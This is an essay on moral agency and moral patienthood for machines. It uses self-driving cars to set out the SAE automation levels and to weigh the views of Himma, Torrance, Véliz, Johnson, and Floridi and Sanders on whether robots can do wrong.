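# Whether robots can be moral agents: moral agency, moral patienthood and self-driving cars

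## What moral agents, moral patients and self-driving cars are

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold to moral requirements. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, because its interests count for its own sake. Nearly every adult human is both. Philosophers have long argued over which animals are moral patients, and in the past few decades they have asked whether a machine could be an agent, a patient or both. Self-driving cars are a concrete case for that question, since they already move among pedestrians with nobody at the wheel.

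A child of about five runs after a ball into the path of a driverless car on a residential street. An adult passenger is sitting in the back of the car, and a dog is standing on the pavement. Which of the four can do wrong, and which can be wronged?

Anyone who carelessly ran the child down would wrong her directly, not only her parents. It is less clear whether she does wrong by running out. Adults scold a five-year-old for this mostly to teach her, and few would blame her as they would blame an adult who ran out for a bet. She is a moral patient but not yet much of a moral agent. The dog can feel pain, so most people would now say that a driver who hit it for fun had wronged the dog as well as its owner. But if the dog bolted and caused a crash, hardly anyone would say it had failed in a duty.

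The passenger is a moral agent even while she sits doing nothing, because moral agency is a capacity she has whether or not she is using it. If she had an emergency stop lever, saw the child, and didn't pull the lever because she was late for work, she would have done something wrong. A moral agent need not be a good person, since murderers are moral agents too. The passenger is also a moral patient, and the company running the car would wrong her if it knowingly sent her out with bad brakes.

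According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022), a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian at a crossing has to detect that something is there, recognise it as a pedestrian, predict whether it will step into the road, and slow down or stop. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the data, and neural networks trained on examples typically process it. Each step can fail separately. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a self-driving vehicle's software apparently switched between the labels "vehicle", "person" and "other object" as Elaine Herzberg walked her bicycle across the road, and the vehicle struck and killed her.

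That description doesn't settle whether a car acts rightly by stopping or wrongly by failing to stop. A loose roof tile can kill a child, but nobody thinks the tile acted wrongly. Moral agency requires more than causing a harm that matters morally, and the dispute is about what else it requires.

### The four combinations

Because agency and patienthood are different properties, there are four ways to have or lack them.

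| | Moral patient | Not a moral patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral agent** | The adult passenger | Disputed: perhaps a company, perhaps some future robot |
| **Not a moral agent** | The dog; a newborn baby | The ball; a parked car with its engine off |

Most people accept the examples in three of the table's cells, though philosophers have not always agreed on how to fill them. Kant denied that animals have moral standing and thought that our duties concerning them are duties to other people, so on his view the dog is not a moral patient. Bentham held instead that moral standing depends on the capacity to suffer, and his view has had more influence on how people now think about animals. Some writers on animal ethics use "moral patient" only for beings that have moral standing but are not agents. Most authors use the wider sense, in which the passenger is both an agent and a patient.

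The top right cell is the one in dispute. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports the usual understanding that all agents are also patients, but some patients are not agents. He mentions Kant's framework as an example. For Kant, the power to reason about what one ought to do puts a being under moral requirements and also makes it an end in itself, something that others may not treat as a mere tool, so nothing could be an agent without being a patient. Müller gives another reason that people tie the two together. They usually suppose that a responsible agent must be a person, and they associate personhood with free will and with phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences. A being with experiences looks like a good candidate for having interests as well.

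Neither reason is conclusive. People blame a car maker for hiding a brake defect, and they don't always mean particular managers. Yet it is hard to say how anyone could wrong the company itself, rather than its staff, customers and shareholders. If people literally mean to blame the company, then it belongs in the cell. But this may be shorthand for blaming the people inside it, in which case the cell may be empty, as many philosophers would say it is. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made the best-known case for putting some machines in the cell in 2004.

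Whether every moral agent is also a moral patient affects how people may treat robots. If a robot were an agent but not a patient, it could literally act wrongly, yet people could scrap it without wronging it. If all agents are patients, anyone who builds a machine that can do wrong has also built something that others can wrong, and scrapping it needs a justification.

### Three uses of the word "agent"

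Some of the disagreement is about words, because engineers and philosophers use "agent" for different things.

To a software engineer, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it with some independence, usually to do a job for somebody. A robotaxi's driving software and a program that buys and sells shares are both agents in this sense. Engineers can call them agents without answering any questions about minds or morality.

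Philosophers of action use "agent" for a being that acts on goals, doing something because it wants an outcome and believes the action is a way to get it. A dog chasing a ball is an agent in this sense. It is debatable whether a self-driving car is one. The car drives to the passenger's address and steers around obstacles, which looks like pursuing a goal, but a sceptic will answer that the goal belongs to the passenger and the engineers, and that the car only behaves as if it had one.

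A moral agent must also be subject to moral requirements, so that it can act rightly or wrongly. The dog wants the ball and knows how to get it, but we don't hold it to any duty, so having goals is not enough to make something a moral agent.

The slide from one sense to another happens in the literature as well as in conversation. Müller points out that several authors speak of "artificial moral agents" in a sense borrowed from software engineering, and that in this sense questions of responsibility and rights do not arise. He cites the philosopher James Moor, who in 2006 sorted machines into four kinds:

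- ethical impact agents, such as a robot jockey
- implicit ethical agents, such as a safe autopilot
- explicit ethical agents, which might use formal methods to estimate the utility of an action
- full ethical agents, which make explicit ethical judgements and can generally give reasonable justifications for them, as an average adult human can

In Moor's scheme, a car that brakes reliably for children is the same kind of ethical agent as the autopilot. A car that scored each possible path by the injuries it would probably cause, and took the path with the best score, would come close to Moor's explicit kind. Someone can accept both classifications and still deny that either car is a moral agent as defined above. So when an author says that ethical machines already exist, it helps to check which of Moor's kinds the author means.

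### Machine autonomy and personal autonomy

"Autonomous" is similarly confusing because it has two meanings. Machine autonomy means operating in response to the surroundings without real-time human control. A self-driving car has it because the car adjusts to traffic while no human steers, whereas a remote-controlled toy car lacks it because a child decides every turn. Personal autonomy means governing oneself by values one has reflected on and made one's own. For example, an adult passenger in the self-driving car can ask herself whether she cares too much about being on time, and change.

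Müller treats the technical notion of autonomy as weaker than the philosophical one. In the technical sense, a system is autonomous to some degree, relative to human control. Philosophers treat the stronger notion as the basis of responsibility and personhood. Müller concludes that a system can have some technical autonomy without raising any issue of responsibility.

The technical notion of autonomy is relative, as an example in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually known as J3016, shows. A driverless vehicle detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A person in a remote office looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to go on. The vehicle does all the steering and braking throughout, so it has machine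 autonomy in those respects, but it depends on a human to identify the bag. If the person in the office did the steering, SAE International would not count it as driving automation, so a full-size car under remote control is excluded just as the toy is.

Personal autonomy doesn't depend on the ability to operate unaided. A paralysed adult who needs a carer for every movement can govern her life by her own values as fully as anyone. The toy car, the self-driving car and the adult therefore don't belong on a single scale. The self-driving car has much more machine autonomy than the toy, but it takes a separate argument to show that increasing machine autonomy brings it any closer to the adult's personal autonomy, which is the kind that matters for blame.

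### Who drives at each level

SAE International, an association of more than 128,000 engineers and technical experts, publishes the standard J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the human and the system divide the work of driving. That work covers steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not strategic choices such as whether to make a trip and where to go.

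| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system can't go on | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Human | Human | Human | No design limit |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one of the two, human the other | Human, with limited help | Human | Set conditions |
| 2, partial | System does both, under supervision | Human, with limited help | Human | Set conditions |
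| 3, conditional | System | System | Human, when the system requests it or the vehicle evidently fails | Set conditions |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive |

Who is responsible for braking for the child depends on the car's level of automation. At Level 0 the human is driving throughout, though the car may still brake on its own, because many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking. SAE International excludes such features from its scheme because they intervene only for a moment and don't take over any part of the driving on a sustained basis. At Level 2 the system may be controlling both steering and speed, but a person who is looking at a phone when the child appears is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. At Level 3 the person is allowed to look away but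 must be ready to take over on request. The system must brake for the child, since the standard counts such urgent responses as part of normal operation. At Level 4 nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. If the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle, it brings the car to a safe state, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.

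Those conditions are called the operational design domain, and they include the roads, places, speeds, weather and times of day in which the designers meant a system to work. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The domain can matter more than the level. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, and SAE International observes that a Level 3 system on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much higher technical bar. A driverless car that has to stay inside one city centre is not at Level 5, however well it drives there.

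In the standard, the level numbers are names for different divisions of labour. They don't rank features by merit or sophistication, and there are no fractional levels such as 2.5. A level applies to the feature in use at the time, so one car may be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 when it parks itself. Manufacturers assign levels according to what they designed the feature to do, and no set of tests could conclusively measure them. A Level 3 car therefore doesn't become a Level 4 car when the person at the wheel falls asleep. The standard also defines roles such as "driver" in a technical sense, and SAE International notes that the word may mean something else in law.

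The committee rejects the word "autonomous". It explains that robotics researchers used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but that people later stretched it to mean simply "automated". The broader use hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help for something important, in which case "cooperative" would be a better word. The committee's other objection, which is close to the distinction drawn above, is that autonomy in law means self-governance, and "even the most advanced ADSs are not 'self-governing'". An ADS, or automated driving system, is a system at Level 3 or above. These systems run on algorithms and obey users' commands. The committee also rejects "self-driving", because people disagree about what driving includes.

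Few people have followed SAE's advice to avoid the word "autonomous". Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) define an "autonomous vehicle" as one that meets SAE's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. The SAE scheme is itself due for revision. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version of J3016, remains the published edition, but the German standards institute lists a successor in preparation, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

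### What is on public roads in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary commercial service in a number of American cities. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, announced on October 14 that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could download its app and hail a "fully autonomous" ride (*From the road*, 2026). It said it had carried hundreds of thousands of riders in those cities since opening there earlier in the year. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service operated in 14 cities in September. *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (RTTNews, 2026) reports a fleet of more than 4,000 vehicles and adds that Tesla offers driverless rides in several cities, including Austin, Dallas and Miami.

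"Fully autonomous" is not one of SAE's levels. A service with no human driver and a limited territory most naturally counts as Level 4. The limited territory rules out Level 5, so none of the robotaxi services just described is at that level. An empty driver's seat doesn't quite prove that a vehicle is at Level 4, because the 2021 standard also allows one at Level 3 if a remote human is ready to take over the driving when the system prompts them.

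In June 2023 the California DMV (2023) gave Mercedes-Benz a permit to offer its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, on designated highways under certain conditions. It was the state's first authorisation to sell or lease vehicles with an automated driving system to the public. LaCroix classed most vehicles on the road in 2022 as Level 0 or 1, and gave Tesla's Autopilot as an example of Level 2, where the law still required a human driver to stay attentive at all times.

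Many more companies are testing self-driving cars than carrying paying passengers in them. The California DMV (2026) listed 26 holders of permits to test with a safety driver as of October 23, including Nvidia, Nissan and Zoox. SAE classes a test car designed for Level 4 as Level 4, not Level 2, even when a person is supervising it. A company needs a deployment permit to charge the public for rides outside a testing programme, and Waymo has held one since the California DMV (2021) issued it.

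Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, from a trucking magazine, reports that police in San Bruno pulled over a driverless car for an illegal U-turn but issued no citation, because there was no human driver to cite under state law. California's new rules let police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. This closes the gap in traffic enforcement without requiring anyone to decide whether the car did wrong.

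### Three questions to keep apart

People who ask whether a self-driving car is a moral agent may be asking any of three things.

One question is whether a machine *could* be a moral agent. The answer depends on what moral agency requires, which might be consciousness or the ability to act for moral reasons, and on whether anything people manufacture could meet those requirements. Data about robotaxis can't answer this question alone.

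Another question is whether any car on the road is a moral agent now. Facts about cars matter here, but only once we have some view of what makes something a moral agent. Someone who thinks a machine could be a moral agent in principle can still decide that a present-day robotaxi, which goes where a passenger sends it and runs on software that its makers wrote or trained, falls well short.

Another question is whether anyone should build an artificial moral agent, meaning a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them without real-time human input. A person could believe that such machines are possible and still oppose building them. The question also arises for people who deny that a machine could ever be a moral agent in the full sense, because a company could still build one that sorts options into permissible and impermissible and acts on the result, and call those outputs moral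 judgements. Whether that would be a good idea depends on what the machine is for, how well it works, and what the people around it come to leave to it.

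## The view that a moral agent must be a conscious being

Many people would say that a self-driving car can't do wrong because it isn't conscious. It may detect a child and brake, or fail to brake, but it has no experience of seeing her and would feel nothing if it hit her. Several philosophers have developed this reaction into an argument that a machine must be conscious to be a moral agent. If they are right, driving more safely than any human would not make a car a moral agent.

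### Himma's conditions

Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from accountability. A moral agent, on his account, is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards, and he asks which capacities that takes. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, quote the definition he reaches, which has four conditions:

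1. The being is an agent, meaning that it can have mental states such as beliefs and intentions, and act on them.
2. It can choose freely.
3. It can deliberate about what it ought to do.
4. It can understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases.

In Himma's view, a dog meets the first condition, though it can't deliberate on reasons as people can. A tree doesn't meet it, because growing leaves isn't an act. The condition on free choice excludes someone whom another person has drugged into an irresistible rage. The last condition requires having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people, recognizing which facts make a principle relevant, and judging clear cases correctly, such as whether it is wrong to set fire to a person. A moral agent doesn't have to be good at resolving dilemmas.

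Himma acknowledges that none of the four conditions mentions consciousness, but he argues that each of the capacities presupposes it. One of his reasons concerns accountability. He thinks praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame, and that it would be irrational to censure something unconscious, however sophisticated its computations.

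A reader can accept all four conditions and reject this step, as Semler (2025) does in *On Artificial Moral Agency*. The appeal to pride and shame also relies on states that feel good or bad. A being that saw colours and heard sounds but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious, but scolding it would be pointless. So if the appeal works, it seems to show that moral agents need feelings, which is more than Himma set out to show.

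Himma thinks that whether a machine could be a moral agent depends on whether it could be conscious. He doesn't think that being manufactured would settle the question, since, as Tolmeijer and colleagues report, he allows that one being, such as a clone, can be both a natural and an artificial agent.

### Torrance's organic view

Himma's conclusion raises the question of whether a computer could be conscious. Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* (2008), describes what he calls the organic view, on which it probably couldn't. According to this view, humanoid robots built on present computing technology can't be full moral agents, or proper objects of moral concern for their own sake, because they lack certain properties of living organisms. Torrance asks people who design ethical machines to take the view seriously, but adds that it "may not be correct".

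In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) rejects the organic view and reads it as making moral patienthood a necessary condition of moral agency. On that reading, if a self-driving car is not sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad, then it is not a moral patient and so cannot be a moral agent.

1. Only something that organises and maintains itself biologically, as an organism does, can be sentient.
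2. Only a sentient being can be a moral patient.
3. Only a moral patient can be a full moral agent.
4. A self-driving car doesn't organise and maintain itself biologically.
5. So the car isn't sentient (from 1 and 4).
6. So the car isn't a moral patient (from 2 and 5).
7. So the car isn't a full moral agent (from 3 and 6).

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Premise 4 looks hard to reject. An animal's body turns food into new tissue and heals its own cuts. A robotaxi might drive itself to a charger, but mechanics replace its brake pads, and nothing the car does rebuilds its own parts.

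Premise 1 is much more doubtful, because nobody has established what physical make-up sentience requires. Torrance writes only that computational systems are "unlikely" to be sentient, however advanced they are, so steps 5 to 7 should include "probably". The premise also doesn't exclude all artificial beings. An engineered organism that grew and repaired itself might qualify, and Philosophy Now's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics* mentions that people who deny robots moral status because they lack biological structure may treat organic artificial agents differently.

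Premise 2 has wide support. In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2014) defends a similar claim, that a being's moral status depends on its ability to consciously experience satisfaction or suffering. But some philosophers disagree. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that a being could be a moral patient without having any welfare, because its autonomy could deserve respect even if nothing could make its life go better or worse for it.

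Torrance's own argument for premise 3 relies on what he calls empathic rationality, roughly a way of reasoning that draws on a feel for what other beings undergo. He thinks that moral agents need it and that a system without sentience can't exercise it. If he is right, every full moral agent is sentient. Most people also think that every sentient being is a moral patient, and the two claims together imply premise 3.

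But then the argument doesn't need patienthood. If moral agency requires empathic rationality and empathic rationality requires sentience, a car that isn't sentient isn't a moral agent, whether or not anyone can wrong it. A defender of the organic view could drop premises 2 and 3 and still conclude that the car is not a moral agent. Tollon's denial that agents must be patients therefore doesn't refute this shorter argument, and he needs a separate reply to it.

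### Véliz's moral zombies

The shorter argument depends on the claim that a being without feelings can't reason morally. Véliz (2021) gives the fullest defence of that claim in *Moral zombies*.

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that behaves exactly as the person does but has no experiences. Véliz argues that we can't coherently think of zombies as moral agents. They would give to charity and protect the vulnerable, and they would also insult and betray people, all without feeling sympathy or guilt. She grants that we can imagine them having a huge effect on the world, for good or ill, but hurricanes also have large effects without being moral agents. She regards present-day algorithms as partial zombies, because they do some of the jobs of human decision-makers and feel nothing.

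Véliz first asks which kind of autonomy matters for moral agency. She considers eight meanings of the word collected by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and discards six. One of the six is getting around in the world without help, which is close to machine autonomy, and Véliz points out that tornadoes do this too. She keeps self-governance and responsiveness to reasons, and thinks a self-driving car has neither. It can't wake up one day wanting to enjoy the countryside and refuse to take its owner to work, and it can't assess whether the goal it was built for is worth pursuing.

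Véliz's argument centres on her account of moral reasons. Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the person's struggle is an instruction for the robot, not a reason. The robot doesn't want to relieve the person's aching arms and has no idea what aching arms feel like. For a moral agent, a reason is something that matters to it, and nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. Véliz infers that such a being can't act for moral reasons, and therefore can't be answerable to others for how it treats them.

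A self-driving car might brake for the child because its software assigns a very large penalty to any path that hits a pedestrian. Véliz would say that this penalty is a weight attached to an item on a list, not one of the car's values. The same arithmetic would protect paper bags if somebody attached the weight to them. She also merges Moor's explicit and full ethical agents into a single category, because she thinks that nothing could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without sentience.

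Some of Véliz's examples are weaker than her argument. She says that if a moral zombie has never felt pain, it is unclear whether it responds to your reasons when you ask it to stop standing on your foot. Yet people born unable to feel physical pain can surely get off your foot for the right reason. Véliz has an answer, because she thinks we can sympathise with kinds of pain we have never had, as when someone who has never given birth wants to relieve a woman in labour. We only need to know what some pleasures and pains are like. But that makes the requirement quite weak, and it raises the question of why a little experience of discomfort should make such a difference to what a being can understand.

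Véliz also claims that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only programme it. This is harder to defend now than it was in 2021, because people argue with chatbots and see them change their answers. Véliz can reply that the chatbot still doesn't care about the reasons it was given. That seems right as a statement of her view, but the contrast between persuading and programming then presupposes her claim about caring and so can't support it.

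So a lot depends on whether caring requires feeling. Véliz calls her position Humean, after David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without some sentiment. Kantians will disagree. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Kantian conception of a moral agent requires a capacity to rise above feelings and passions and act for the sake of the moral law. If duty can move people independently of feeling, it is less obvious that a being without feelings can't act from duty. But it doesn't follow that such a being can, because the people Kant had in mind had feelings to rise above.

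Psychopaths are a hard case for Véliz because they are sentient, yet she agrees with those who deny that they are full moral agents. They feel pleasure and pain and are often intelligent, but they lack remorse and show no sympathy for their victims. She answers that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that moral emotions, which require sentience, may also be necessary. She cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain also tend to be more callous. This correlation fits her view, but it can't show that insensitivity to pain causes callousness, and everyone studied has some sentience.

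Véliz's opponents may say that a machine that behaved just like a moral agent would be one, whether or not it felt anything. Véliz doubts that anyone will build such a machine, because engineers have to give it proxies for moral reasons. For example, a rule against making people cry is a reasonable proxy for not making them suffer, but it fails when a child needs a vaccination. Programmers can add an exception for vaccinations, but they won't foresee every case. This is a serious practical worry about robots that follow rules, but it doesn't answer the opponents, who are asking about a machine that gets all those cases right. Véliz also replies that calling machines moral agents would let the people who make and use them escape blame. That may be a good reason to avoid calling them moral agents, but it isn't evidence that they aren't.

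### Johnson's moral entities

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, reaches the same verdict as Véliz about machines without relying on feelings. She takes five conditions for action from the standard philosophical account:

1. The agent has internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
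4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a patient, someone it can help or harm.

A computer can meet all of these conditions except the first. When the car brakes for the child, its internal states cause the brakes to engage, the car slows, and the child is unharmed. But Johnson denies that those internal states are mental, and says that even if they were, they wouldn't include an intending to act. She illustrates an intending to act with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John picks up a gun and shoots her, while Jack doesn't. The difference is that John freely formed an intending to act.

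One objection is that a neural network might be free, since even its programmers can't always predict its behaviour. Johnson replies that we can't know whether unpredictability in a computer is like human freedom in the way that matters morally. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers "can never be" independent moral agents. It supports only the weaker conclusion that we can't tell whether they can be.

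In the more original part of her paper, Johnson calls computers moral entities, though not moral agents. She says that artefacts have intentionality, in the sense that their makers have designed them to behave in certain ways when they receive certain inputs. She doesn't mean that anyone can wrong them. A landmine is a moral entity too. Suppose a mine kills a child who steps on it many years after a war. Nobody intended to kill that child, but her death is unlike a death from a falling rock, because a designer made the mine to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to bury it. The designer, the artefact and the user act together, and all three are open to moral evaluation.

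Learning doesn't change this, in her view. She considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and gets better at it with practice, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. The program still learns the way someone programmed it to, so she concludes that the people involved are taking a risk with something they don't fully understand. The same would apply to a company that puts a learned driving policy (a trained model that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking) on the road. If the car hits the child, the company can't say that no human is responsible because the car worked out its own way of driving.

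Johnson explains convincingly why the people involved are still moral agents, but it is harder to see how this shows that the car isn't one too. Parents and teachers also shape a child deliberately, often without knowing how she will turn out, and she still becomes a moral agent. To exclude the car, Johnson has to go back to her first condition and the claim that a computer has no mental states or freedom.

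### Consciousness, sentience and patienthood

These authors set different requirements for moral agency, and a being could meet one and fail another. They are often grouped together because they are taken to hold that machines can't be moral agents without being conscious.

| Claim | What it would exclude | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency needs consciousness | A zombie | Himma |
| Moral agency needs sentience | A being that sees and hears but finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant | Véliz; Torrance, for empathic rationality |
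| Moral agency needs patienthood | A being that nobody could wrong | The organic view, as Tollon reads it |

Every sentient being is conscious, so anyone who accepts that moral agents must be sentient has to accept that they must be conscious, but not the other way round. Véliz defends the stronger claim, that they must be sentient, because she thinks pleasure, pain and emotion matter most for moral agency and allows that there could be conscious experience without them.

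How the claim about patienthood relates to the other claims depends on what makes something a patient. If sentience makes something a patient, then all sentient agents are patients. If Mogensen is right, a being could be a patient because its autonomy deserves respect, yet fail Véliz's test because it feels nothing.

Johnson's argument, as she states it, doesn't need any of the three. She requires a moral agent to have mental states and a free intending to act. Someone who thinks that all genuine mental states are conscious will agree with Himma, but Johnson doesn't argue for that further claim.

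This literature also uses "consciousness" to mean awareness of particular facts when acting, which is easy to confuse with these other uses. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, reports Levy's thesis that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are conscious of some of the facts that make it morally significant. On this view, the passenger who never noticed the child isn't to blame for leaving the emergency lever alone, although she was awake and had feelings at the time. Evidence for Levy's thesis therefore doesn't show that moral agents need to feel pleasure or pain. Shepherd (2020) thinks the debates haven't yet settled what about consciousness seems so important for moral status and responsibility, and the variety of claims in the table tends to support him.

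### Companies that nobody thinks are conscious

A car maker that hides a brake defect is a possible counterexample to the view that moral agents must be conscious. Few people think the company has experiences beyond those of its staff. If it has none and is still a moral agent, consciousness isn't necessary for moral agency.

Defenders of the consciousness requirement usually reply that a company's members are conscious. When a company deliberates about a recall, the people in the meeting do the deliberating, and they can understand what a brake failure does to a family and feel ashamed of having kept quiet. On this view, a company is at most an agent that meets the requirement through its members, so it is not an example of moral agency without any consciousness.

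The reply is easiest to accept when a particular member is at fault. But suppose one team knows that a sensor fails in hard frost, another knows that the cars are going to a cold city, and the company has no procedure for combining these facts. Perhaps no individual did anything wrong, but we may still want to say that the company should have known. If this is literally true, the company is at fault and no conscious being is, even though every thought that contributed to the fault was someone's conscious thought. The reply therefore survives, but only if it requires that an agent contain conscious members, not that a conscious being commit each wrong.

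A self-driving car does not seem able to meet the requirement in the same way, through its engineers. A company's members make up the company and decide on its behalf, but the engineers aren't parts of the car, and they may be asleep when the child runs into the road. The company and its fleet together would be a better candidate. This is close to Johnson's view that the car contributes to an action without being an agent by itself.

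Companies are a bigger problem for the claim that every moral agent is a moral patient. Someone who grants that a company can act wrongly through its conscious members may still doubt that anyone can wrong the company itself. To defend premise 3 of the organic view, its supporters have to say either that companies get patienthood, as well as agency, from their members, or that companies aren't full moral agents. The word "full" allows the second reply, but supporters would need a reason to deny that companies are full agents, or the premise would become true by definition.

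### Consciousness that nobody can verify

I can feel my own headache but not yours. Philosophers call the difficulty of knowing about anyone else's experiences the problem of other minds, and *Do others mind?* uses it to argue against requiring moral agents to have inner mental states. We treat other people as moral agents without checking that they have experiences, so demanding proof from a machine would hold it to a standard that no human has met.

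Defenders of this view can reply that a condition still applies when we can't tell whether something meets it. Murder requires intention, even though a jury can't look inside a defendant's head. If the jurors can't tell what the defendant intended, they should be unsure whether it was murder. Torrance (2014) takes a similar view of moral status, holding that a being's capacity for conscious suffering is an objective fact about it, whatever other people find out or agree on.

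We have evidence, though not proof, that other people are conscious. They have nervous systems like ours, share our evolutionary history, and flinch and cry out when something hurts them. We have no comparable evidence that a robotaxi is conscious. Véliz admits that she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but adds that she can't prove it of rocks either. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient, but allows that caution may be warranted if machines ever become very similar to us.

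The consciousness requirement works well for present-day cars, but it would be harder to apply to a machine that talked about its feelings. A robot trained on human writing would probably describe guilt convincingly whether or not it had ever felt any, so its words would be poor evidence either way. Someone who holds that moral agency requires consciousness would then have to say that they don't know whether the robot is a moral agent.

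## The view that a machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient

Other philosophers think moral agency doesn't depend on feelings, so we can say whether a robot is a moral agent without knowing whether it feels guilt. If they are right, and if nobody can wrong a being that has no experiences, then a machine without experiences could do wrong even though nobody could wrong it. The philosophers who did most to get machine agency taken seriously accepted the first of these claims, about agency, but not the second, about patienthood.

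### Floridi and Sanders on mindless morality

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend a concept of moral agent that doesn't require free will, mental states or responsibility. They call their subject "mind-less morality". Their method starts from the idea that people can describe the same thing by different features. Suppose three people are discussing a used car. The owner talks about the alarm and the garage, a mechanic talks about the engine and the paintwork, and an insurer talks about repair costs and market value. All three may be right, and may seem to disagree only because each describes different features.

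Floridi and Sanders call such a set of features a level of abstraction. More exactly, it is a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a declared range of values and a statement of which feature of the thing it stands for. For example, the car's speed in miles per hour is an observable. Floridi and Sanders hold that whether something is an agent always depends on the level at which we describe it, but that some levels are better than others because they explain more or fit the data better.

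If an agent were anything that brings about a change, earthquakes would be agents. So they add three criteria, which a thing has to meet at the chosen level:

- Interactivity: the thing and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without an outside stimulus. This is much weaker than personal autonomy.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes, as something does when it learns from experience.

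Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can do things that cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents in a hospital, one of which kills a patient while the other cures her. Both respond to new information, could have acted differently, and have revised their methods in light of earlier cases. One is a human and the other is a machine, but an observer who has only these facts can't tell which is which. They infer that if the human is a moral agent at this level, so is the machine.

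They use a threshold to separate good agents from evil ones. A threshold function *f* takes the values of the observables, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, and returns a number. The agent is good if *f*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) ≤ *t* at all times, where *t* is a tolerance that people have chosen, and evil if some action takes the number above *t*. For an email filter, the function might give the percentage of messages it puts in the wrong folder.

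### Running the criteria on a self-driving car

A self-driving car easily counts as interactive, because it brakes when a child runs out, and the child may jump back when she sees it coming. It probably also counts as autonomous if, for example, an internal timer triggers a check of its sensors.

Adaptability is harder to judge. Suppose the car uses a trained model that stays fixed during every trip, and engineers retrain it every few weeks on data from the whole fleet. A pedestrian who watches for one afternoon sees no change in how the car responds. A resident who watches for a year notices that the cars used to stop behind double-parked vans and now edge round them. An engineer sees people running a fixed training procedure that replaces one set of numbers with another. The cars therefore adapt at the resident's level, but not at the pedestrian's or the engineer's.

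Floridi and Sanders accept results like this. One of their examples is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in the game, containing coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made, and if it draws or wins, the operator adds some. After enough games it never loses. Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, so at that level Menace isn't an agent, but it is one at the level of a whole tournament, where an observer sees it improve. Someone who has read the instructions for moving the beads can see that the same procedure operates throughout, and at that level Menace again isn't an agent.

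Since a self-driving car can kill a child or avoid doing so, it is a moral agent at the resident's level. Its threshold function might be the number of injuries it causes per million miles.

This makes it hard to say whether the car did wrong. The engineer knows more about the car than the resident does, and it would be strange if the wrong disappeared once somebody read the training code. Floridi and Sanders could answer that a complete enough description of a brain might show that human learning is a fixed procedure too, in which case people would also stop being agents at that level. That seems a fair answer to someone who thinks running on code rules out agency. But neither that answer nor the three criteria settle which level to use when we are asking about wrongdoing.

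### Accountability, responsibility and the "pure agent"

Floridi and Sanders don't think anyone should blame the car. They call an agent accountable for something good or evil if it is the source of it. To be responsible as well, and so open to praise or blame, the agent needs the right intentional states. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while trying hard to avoid both, so they count him as accountable but not responsible. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing walker is the source of something good, even though the dog treats the search as a game. They think their critics confuse identifying which agent an action came from with judging whether that agent deserves blame.

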